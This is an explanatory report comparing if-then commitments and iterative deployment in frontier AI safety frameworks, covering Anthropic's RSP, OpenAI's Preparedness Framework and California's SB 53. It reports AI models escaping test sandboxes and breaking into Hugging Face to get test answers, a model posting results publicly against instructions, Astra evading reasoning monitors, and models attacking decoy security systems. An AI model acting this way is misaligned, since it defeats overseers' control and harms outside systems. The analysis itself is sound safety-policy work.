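# Fixing Responses in Advance or Revising as You Learn: Two Approaches to Frontier AI Safety Plans

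## Planning for AI capabilities that do not exist yet

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

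Much of what frontier AI safety plans cover did not exist when the companies wrote them. A company may describe what it will do once a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, well before it has any such model to examine. One approach is to make an if-then commitment, which states in advance that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place, and that the company will delay the model if Y is not ready. The other is iterative deployment, in which the company releases systems in steps, watches what happens and revises the safeguards as it learns. A company can easily combine the two, and all twelve companies in METR's survey have some provision for updating their frameworks. Flood and coastal planners face a similar difficulty with future sea level rise. Their method, adaptive pathways planning, has elements of both approaches. They map possible sequences of works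 in advance, then monitor indicators to decide when to move from one to the next.

### Who plans, and against what

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act places heavier duties on frontier developers whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. The operation count is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can be sure what the finished model will be able to do.

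The same law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic uses the word for much larger harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and it deals with the statutory meaning in separate documents. So two companies can both promise to prevent catastrophe but mean events of very different sizes.

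Four dangers come up repeatedly, including chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, warned in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that a model that could replace an expert adviser would greatly increase the number of people able to make and use such weapons.

OpenAI defined its "Critical" level for cybersecurity before any of its models met it, and Astra has since become the first model it placed at that level. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction.

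Loss of control means that a model evades the people meant to direct it. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, where a heavily used model could tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about its own safety. The remaining danger, AI that speeds up AI research, is indirect because it could bring on all the others very quickly.

Companies do not all plan for the same capabilities. METR found that the most common were weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation.

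A safety plan can impose requirements at three points: while the developer trains a model, when its staff begin to use it, and when it releases the model to outsiders. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases the timing on the severity of the danger. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it.

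The early stages matter because a thief can steal a model, or the model can do damage, before any customer uses it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*). A plan that applied only at release would not have covered this incident. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model passes from one stage to the next. It went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, the phase of training that uses rewards. The paper's stated ideal is the safety case, a structured argument, backed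 by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use.

Practice across the industry is less consistent. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey, nine contain conditions for halting a release, eight contain conditions for halting development, and only six contain both.

### Tests and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes a demanding one. Researchers recruit people with no relevant expertise and give them laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of making a biological weapon, using a harmless substitute for the pathogen. Some participants can use the AI model, and the rest serve as a control group. If the participants with the model do much better, the model is providing help that a textbook or search engine does not.

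Such trials are expensive and slow, so developers mostly rely on quicker tests, such as written questions about biology. These tests are designed to be easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be a useful adviser to a weapon-maker. Passing is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because a model that can answer questions about a procedure may still be unable to guide a novice through it.

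A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to prevent a capability from causing harm. One example is a classifier, a separate program that checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks content about weapons. Anthropic (2026) developed such classifiers to meet AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Each level is a set of safeguards, stricter for more capable models.

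Building the classifier is only part of the work. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, lists the rest in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast and cheap. Other staff handled complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decided which customers to exempt, and made sure that partner companies offering the same models ran the same checks. All of this takes time, so a developer that starts on the day a dangerous model appears will not have its safeguards ready when they are needed.

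### A river gauge

How early is early enough? Planners have a small vocabulary for the question, and it is easiest to learn on a river.

Suppose a town floods when the river reaches 5 metres. That level is the threshold, the point at which the present defences are no longer enough. The town owns a temporary barrier, which a crew needs six hours to put up. That is the lead time, the delay between deciding to act and having a response that works. The indicator is the quantity the town measures, here the height of the water at an upstream gauge.

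If the crew waits for 5 metres, the barrier goes up in a flooded street. In the worst storm on record the river rose 20 centimetres an hour, so it could climb 1.2 metres while the crew works. The gauge may also read 10 centimetres too low. The town therefore needs a trigger, a reading at which work must begin, and can calculate it:

trigger = threshold − (fastest rise × lead time) − measurement error

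That gives 5 − 1.2 − 0.1 = 3.7 metres. The 1.3-metre gap between the trigger and the threshold is the safety buffer. "If the gauge reads 3.7 metres, put up the barrier" is a branch, which is one condition together with its response. The town's plan may have several branches, including one for evacuating the lowest streets at a higher reading.

Under the formula, a slower response requires a lower trigger. If the crew needed twelve hours, the trigger would fall to 2.5 metres, a height the river might reach several times a winter without flooding anything. The town would respond to many false alarms, and after a few, someone would propose ignoring the gauge.

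The same terms apply to AI. The threshold might be the ability to walk a novice through making a weapon. The indicator is a test score or the result of a laboratory trial, and the lead time is the time the company needs to get its classifiers and security working. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky calls the dangerous capability itself a "tripwire", which is a threshold in the sense used here. He recommends a buffer so that developers can act when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, without waiting until it has clearly crossed it.

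This calculation is much harder for an AI developer than for the town. The town has records of how fast its river rises, and its gauge and threshold both use metres of water. A developer has a short and unsteady record of how fast models improve, and its indicator is a score on a test that only resembles the danger.

### Choosing early and binding firmly

A response written down in advance can still be easy to change, though people often assume it binds the planner. The timing of a choice doesn't determine how hard it is to undo. Some choices made before the evidence arrives are easy to undo and others are hard, and the same is true of choices made afterward.

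California's legislature set deadlines in advance for reporting AI safety incidents, and developers cannot change them. Under SB 53, a frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Anthropic's first RSP also set safeguards in advance for capabilities that its models did not yet have, but Anthropic kept the power to amend the policy. Under the current version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023, including five times between February and July 2026.

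OpenAI introduced its recent security measures after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments could not by themselves contain highly capable systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced tighter security for the company's research environments and wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning. The company chose these measures and can revise them on its own.

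A court could make safeguards binding even if they were chosen only after incidents occurred. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, the state alleges, the company's AI agents escaped their testing environments. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards, EconoTimes reported. If the state wins, OpenAI will not be free to drop those safeguards when they become inconvenient.

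The amount of detail in a plan also doesn't show how binding it is. Anthropic defined its early safety levels at length in the first RSP but could still amend every line. Vague wording, meanwhile, can have legal force. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks but leaves most of the wording to them, and they may amend the frameworks if they publish a justification. One sentence in Amazon's framework, quoted in METR's survey, has the development team "apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. Taken alone, a sentence like that could be legally binding and still leave a company free to do almost anything.

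Such vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found their commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted all the leading practices its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited five large developers with fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but still criticized their "weak teeth", including missing quantitative thresholds and unclear authority over decisions.

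Readers have mistaken responses chosen early for binding ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and many readers took that as a vow. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic is responsible for that. Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite and is defending his own work, but the earlier revisions support his claim that the policy was open to change.

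He also argues that an early choice can be useful without being firm. He thinks a company that has publicly named the safeguards it considers necessary will be embarrassed to fall short of them, and that this is enough to get its teams to start work. Critics who want firm commitments doubt that embarrassment will still motivate companies once a safeguard becomes expensive. The two sides disagree about how far to trust companies, and they would still disagree even if everyone agreed on which safeguards to choose and when.

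### Timeline

- **September 2023.** Anthropic puts the first RSP into effect on the 19th.
- **May 2024.** Sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks of their own. Four more join later, by METR's count.
- **September 2025.** California's governor signs SB 53 on the 29th, to take effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) records. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act also come to include framework requirements. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces all three laws partly to the companies' voluntary documents.
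- **February 2026.** Anthropic issues RSP version 3.0 on the 24th, separating what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.
- **May 2026.** OpenAI publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework on the 28th. OpenAI (2026) wrote it to show how its practices fit California's law and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI.

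## If-then commitments and how they have worked

### The parts of a commitment

A company that intends to keep an if-then commitment has to settle six things: the condition, the evaluation, the safety buffer, the required safeguard, the delay clause and the escape clause. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, works through an example about chemical and biological weapons that touches on all six.

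The condition in his example is that a model could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He specifies in footnotes that the person has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and that a substantial chance might mean anything above 10%. Changing the budget or the probability threshold could change whether the same model meets the condition.

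Testers may miss an ability that appears once somebody prompts the model more cleverly, trains it a little further or gives it better tools. If the model has memorized similar problems, they may also credit it with an ability it lacks. Karnofsky wants skilled testers with enough time to draw out the model's best performance. The safety buffer leaves some room for abilities they still miss.

The required safeguard must reliably prevent a determined user from getting weapons advice from the model, and must make it highly unlikely that a terrorist group could obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. These requirements leave the method open, so the developer has to find one and show that it works, for instance by having a red team, a group that attacks the system on purpose,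 try to get around it.

Under the delay clause, a developer that can't meet those standards must not release the model, or even store it. In practice, the developer would probably have to stop training when the warning signs appeared. The escape clause says when the commitment lapses. Karnofsky's suggested wording would free a developer if someone who had made no such commitment was close to building a more capable model. Without such a clause, careful companies that kept the commitment could lose the lead to careless ones. But the clause also means that the commitment lapses in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

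### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

Anthropic's first RSP is an early, complete example of if-then commitments. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely follow the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its models at the time at ASL-2, because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that had some low-level ability to act on their own.

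Anthropic promised to test for ASL-3 abilities each time a model's effective compute, meaning the computation used in training adjusted upward for better algorithms, grew fourfold. It also promised to test every three months to catch gains from new tools and further training. A sixfold safety buffer set the trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For illustration, suppose that danger begins at 600 units, which puts the trigger at 100. In the worst case, a model is tested at 99 units, just below the trigger, and the next test comes at 396. That is still short of 600, so training can continue for a while as the testers finish their work.

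The river town's buffer left time to put up the barrier. Anthropic's margin covered only the gap between tests and the time needed to run them, and building new safeguards could take far longer. Anthropic relied on its delay clause to cover the remaining time, since a developer can stop training, unlike a town that can't stop the river.

The ASL-3 safeguards again covered both security and misuse. Security had to be good enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and a state could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic also had to prevent misuse and set a maximum time for responding to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. If Anthropic wasn't ready, it would pause. Its escape clause was narrower than Karnofsky's and allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global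 catastrophe was imminent.

The policy was mostly blank above ASL-3. Anthropic explained in 2026 that it had left those levels blank deliberately because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. Instead, it had made an if-then commitment to publish a definition of ASL-4, and a way of testing for it, before scaling beyond ASL-3.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed with frameworks that were structured differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded four kinds of risk from low to critical and scored each model before and after safeguards. It barred OpenAI from deploying a model that still scored above "medium" with safeguards in place, and from further developing one that still scored above "high". The framework fixed how much risk could remain but let OpenAI choose the safeguards. It also took forecasts into account, so OpenAI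 could start responding before any model reached a given risk level.

Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 listed dangerous capability levels and a range of possible safeguards but, as Karnofsky notes, did not match the safeguards to the levels. The company would decide case by case which safeguards to apply. If they weren't ready, it would either hold back the model or adopt "additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments that month promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would stay below them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Most signatories had not yet written any thresholds, so they were promising to make if-then commitments later.

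### Why commit early?

Two people close to the idea defended it publicly in the autumn of 2023. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had founded the organization from which METR grew. Evan Hubinger was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped to draft the RSP. Between them and Karnofsky, the argument runs roughly as follows:

- Safeguards take time to build, possibly more time than a dangerous capability takes to appear.
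- The pressure to release a model is greatest when it is finished and near a threshold, so that is a bad moment to decide what the threshold requires.
- People who disagree about how dangerous today's models are can still agree on what should happen if a model reaches a stated capability.
- Once one company has published a condition, other companies can adopt it and governments can turn it into a rule for everyone.

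The premise that safeguards take time to prepare has good support. OpenAI accepted in its first framework that measures such as hardened security need "adequate lead time". Anthropic, in a statement that Karnofsky quotes, reported that several teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. But a company could start early without announcing any threshold. Strong security for model weights is useful against almost every danger on the list, and also against dangers nobody has thought of yet, so the exact trigger for it hardly matters.

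The threshold adds a deadline that managers take seriously. Christiano credited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with creating urgency around protective measures. Anthropic agreed in 2026, reporting that the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers. This is the company's assessment of its own policy, though the same document also lists failures.

Hubinger argued that companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than money already in hand, so he wanted to secure commitments before the money arrived. This seems right about human nature, but a company that commits early can still amend its policy once keeping the commitment would mean giving up actual revenue. Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and Anthropic did drop its pause commitment in 2026. Hubinger's premise is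 a reason to commit early only if something makes it hard to back out later.

The hope that people who disagree about AI risk could agree on if-then commitments was partly justified. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can sign up expecting real safeguards soon, while a sceptic can sign up expecting to do little more than some testing. Hubinger thought even supporters of openly released models could accept restrictions that applied only once a model reached a stated capability.

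People who wanted an immediate pause were harder to persuade. They objected that the burden of proof was the wrong way round, because a developer should have to show that its next model would be safe before building it. Hubinger replied that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should press companies to write that condition into their policies. Christiano conceded that a worldwide, well-enforced pause would reduce the risk further, but thought it unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger.

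People who agree on a condition can still disagree about whether a model has met it. Anthropic found that its case for asking others to act was weak because the biological test results were ambiguous.

Hubinger expected governments to find it easy to turn a safety standard into law once most companies had adopted it and a few were ignoring it. Christiano thought published policies would give regulators existing practice to draw on and give the public something definite to criticize, though he insisted that they were no substitute for regulation. This partly happened. Later laws made safety policies compulsory, but California's, for example, let companies decide most of the conditions in them. In 2026, Anthropic concluded that using its thresholds to build wider agreement "did not play out in practice", apart from some small effect.

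Christiano guessed that a very good policy, properly implemented, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He thought Anthropic's proposed ASL-3 threshold was well over 90% likely to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. Both figures were personal judgements, not calculations. He added that people could reasonably object to calling it "responsible" for private companies to run even a 1% risk of extinction.

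The blank upper levels caused a sharper dispute. Critics thought the plan for ASL-4 amounted to asking people to trust that the company could keep scaling and would work something out. Hubinger thought an honest policy should leave an explicit gap there and forbid further scaling until researchers could fill it, because nobody knew what evidence could show that a model capable of taking control from humans was safe. His defence depends on whether the company has to stop while the gap remains, which would make the gap the strictest rule in the document. If the company can carry on, the gap doesn't restrict it.

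### ASL-3 comes into force

Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. By then it had defined the threshold more precisely, as a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how it reached the decision. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the threshold that ASL-2 protections were sufficient. But that model had improved at tasks related to biological weapons, so the company decided to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it hadn't yet established that they were necessary. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of those tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested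 before. Anthropic still didn't know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, which was enough for the RSP to require the stronger protections. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

The central safeguard was a set of classifiers. Anthropic defined forbidden, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. It concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which get past the defences reliably across many requests. Making a weapon takes a long series of steps, many of them prone to failure, so a jailbreak that extracts a single answer is of little use to an attacker. Anthropic also set up slower monitoring of past conversations and paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, which it aimed to patch within days or weeks.

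Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorize access to the model weights. A less familiar one limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A large model's weights are large files, so a thief would need either a long time or a conspicuous burst of traffic to steal them. Anthropic described this control as preliminary.

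Anthropic has never published a figure for what these safeguards cost, so outsiders can't tell how much the company gave up or how severely its commitment was tested. It described the extra computing as "moderate", expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions, and later called the total cost to the company "reasonable". The delay clause wasn't publicly tested either, because Anthropic launched the model with its safeguards already running.

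Anthropic's measures in 2025 were similar to those it described in 2023, but somewhat narrower. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The security work was aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers, but Anthropic had also written in 2023 that theft should be expensive for a state.

On the day of the launch, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of retreating from its promises. Anthropic broadly carried out the commitments it had written in detail, and the charge is strongest for the levels above ASL-3, which it never fully defined. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 before scaling beyond ASL-3. By May 2025 it had worked out enough to rule that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections, but in February 2026 it still described its higher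 levels as "largely undefined".

### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's 2023 framework describes an imaginary scenario in which staff discover a better way to prompt a model and forecast that the next model will reach Critical cybersecurity capability within six months. In the scenario, the company's leaders stop training the new model until safeguards can bring the risk down to "high".

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from tests run over the previous few days that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had already built. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It designated the model Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

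The written rule had changed since 2023. In the first version, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. By April 2025 OpenAI had replaced this with "many hardened real-world critical systems", a lower threshold that would make the rule apply sooner. Under the rule, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This was close to what Hubinger had wanted where a plan left a blank, since the default was to stop. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The update was late, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that it was still under way.

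The evidence that Astra met the condition was strong but not uniform. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), company experts set the model to attack a widely used browser and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to break the official release. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

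Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used those results to argue that Astra fell short of "many hardened" systems, but it chose the more cautious reading.

OpenAI's response was less strict than "halt further development" suggests. On 7 August it paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It paused training more broadly for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it formally declared that Astra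 had reached the Critical level.

Whether this kept the commitment depends on how strictly one reads it. On a lenient reading, the new security requirements were the missing standard, and OpenAI stopped whatever failed to meet them. On a strict reading, all further development of Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had written the standard down. OpenAI set the requirements and judged its own compliance within the same month. Its announcements in August and September list many controls but don't set out a general Critical standard that an outsider could check them against.

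OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. In return, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

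One safeguard had become less dependable in the meantime. OpenAI's monitors check the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorized behaviour, but OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what that reasoning revealed. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. A framework written in 2025 could require monitoring, but nobody could know then how well it would work on a model that didn't exist yet.

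Some of the most useful preparation came from the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test and added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when it was supposed to be solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never targeted them.

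## Iterative deployment and learning from use

OpenAI could not have put its decoy test for Astra into a framework in 2023, because the idea came from an incident that nobody had foreseen. Iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and revising safeguards along the way, relies on learning from such incidents.

### What OpenAI means by it

OpenAI has used iterative deployment since at least 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed deploying less powerful systems first, so that society would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) added that laboratory tests cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a system. OpenAI would therefore release new models to "a steadily broadening group of people" and run them on its own services, where it could watch for misuse and respond. It still tested models before release,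 and spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety.

In 2025 OpenAI linked iterative deployment to its view of how AI progresses. It had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task, to arrive in a sudden jump, in which case developers would learn little about strong systems from weak ones. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company at first withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019 for this reason. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and it could learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

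Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI had released the model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while looking for misuse. The company was therefore already learning from use during an unusually cautious release.

Staged access is easily confused with iterative deployment. With staged access, a company might open a model to a thousand testers in March, to subscribers in April and to everyone in May, without ever looking at what the testers did. This becomes iterative deployment only if what happens in March can change what the company does in April. A company that releases a model without a plan has no such schedule, and may have nobody monitoring the model's use and no way to withdraw it. Publishing a model's weights ends iterative deployment of that model, because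 the developer can no longer see how people use it or take it back.

### The loop in practice

The fullest example comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work on a hard problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case, it posted its results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, so the company paused access to the model.

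The investigation found two main problems. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, but the model could reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The model also recalled its instructions less well as a task went on. OpenAI trained it to recall instructions better, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

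The replays are modest evidence, because a model does not always repeat the same misbehavior and OpenAI graded the results itself. Still, the company found a fault, identified its cause and fixed much of it before expanding access.

### An older argument about small steps

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't list all their goals, compare every possible policy and foresee all the results. He thought they do better to compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, and adjust. Each step tests a prediction, and officials can correct a mistake before it does lasting damage.

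Aaron Wildavsky, also a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to technology in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent particular dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear. A society that spends heavily on preventing the dangers it predicts has less left for those it failed to predict. Wildavsky therefore preferred resilience where dangers are uncertain, and anticipation where people understand them well and expect them to occur.

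If-then commitments rely mostly on anticipation, while iterative deployment relies more on resilience. AI seems to fit Wildavsky's case for resilience because its dangers are uncertain. But resilience only helps a society that can recover from its mistakes, and some of the harms that frontier safety frameworks address might be irreversible.

### Four premises

The case for iterative deployment depends on four premises:

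1. Failures appear first in small and reversible forms.
2. Use reveals dangers that tests miss.
3. Feedback arrives faster than capability grows.
4. The developer acts on what it learns.

**Small and reversible failures.** In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why irreversible harm raises the value of waiting. They were writing about building on wild land, but their reasoning also applies to AI.

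Suppose that releasing a model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for two years, with a 20% chance of permanent harm equivalent to a loss of 70. Releasing it now has an expected value of 20 − (0.2 × 70) = 6, which is better than never releasing it. But if a year of research would show whether the model is dangerous, waiting is better still. The developer gets nothing in the first year, then has an 80% chance of a safe release worth 10 in the second, for an expected value of 8.

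A supporter of iterative deployment can reply that the danger may show up only in use, not in research. In that case the developer could run a trial at a tenth of the full scale. The trial brings benefits of 1 and an average harm of 1.4, followed by the same 80% chance of a safe release, for a total of 1 − 1.4 + 8 = 7.6, which beats an immediate full release. However, this result depends on a smaller trial doing less harm. If one user, or the model itself, could do the full damage during the trial, the total falls to 1 − 14 + 8 = −5, and the developer should not run it.

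OpenAI accepts part of this objection. Its Preparedness Framework reserves capability thresholds for severe harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also concedes in the framework that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards before anyone has experienced them. Learning from use is much better suited to ordinary fraud or bad advice, which a company can observe many times and correct.

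Small trials are likely to miss rare failures. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, a trial of 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. People planning a serious attack will also try to hide it, so a trial that reveals no misuse is weak evidence that nobody is misusing the model.

But tests also miss common failures, as OpenAI's long-running model showed. When OpenAI improved the model's results on tests based on real incidents, the model also behaved better in actual use. This is good evidence that use and testing work best together. However, OpenAI learned all of this from its own staff, so the evidence supports monitored use inside a company more than early release to the public.

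A developer needs time to notice a failure, find its cause and test a remedy, and capabilities may advance in the meantime. OpenAI recognized this problem in 2023, when it warned that AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes "surprisingly quickly". The company published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August 2026, almost three weeks after concluding that its next model might have Critical capability.

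The usual reply is that a developer controls its own pace and can wait to release a model until it has learned from the last one. OpenAI held back parts of Astra in this way. It also used some of the lessons in Astra's tests before release, so the feedback was faster than the published report suggests. But a developer may be less willing to wait if its rivals carry on.

The company that decides whether a failure is serious enough to act on also earns money from the release. In 2023 OpenAI promised to change its deployment plans significantly if the dangers began to outweigh the benefits, but did not say how it would measure either. Supporters of iterative deployment can answer that a company has its own reasons to respond, because customers and journalists notice when a public product fails. Outside attention gives much less protection against failures inside the company, which outsiders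 may never hear about.

### Revising the rules themselves

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) extended the approach from AI systems to the rules for managing them. He observed that other industries took decades to develop mature risk management, and that AI companies may not be able to get firm answers about some dangers until dangerous models exist. He therefore wanted companies to publish rough if-then commitments early, try them out and keep improving them, much as software companies do with an unfinished product.

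In an update before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) was already describing its own rules in similar terms, calling its Preparedness Framework a "living document" based partly on iterative deployment. A company can therefore write a trigger in advance and still treat it as open to revision.

Karnofsky asked critics to pay less attention to whether early commitments were rigorous and more to how often companies revised their frameworks, and whether they listed open questions and eventually settled them. By that standard, he thought companies were moving too slowly in December 2024. Laws are harder to revise, so he suggested that governments might require companies to publish risk practices with certain general features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both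 Anthropic and OpenAI.

The comparison with products has a weakness, because users give feedback on a product every day, but most feedback on a rule against a catastrophe comes from the people it inconveniences. Staff notice immediately when a rule delays their work, but a disaster it prevented is hard to see. A company that revises its rules on this evidence will be tempted to loosen them. Karnofsky noted that Anthropic had made many of its first round of changes to gain flexibility. Revision can also tighten a rule, as when OpenAI lowered its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in 2025, so counting revisions is a poor way to judge whether a policy is improving.

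### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a controlled cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face and four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The models were trying to get the solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability.

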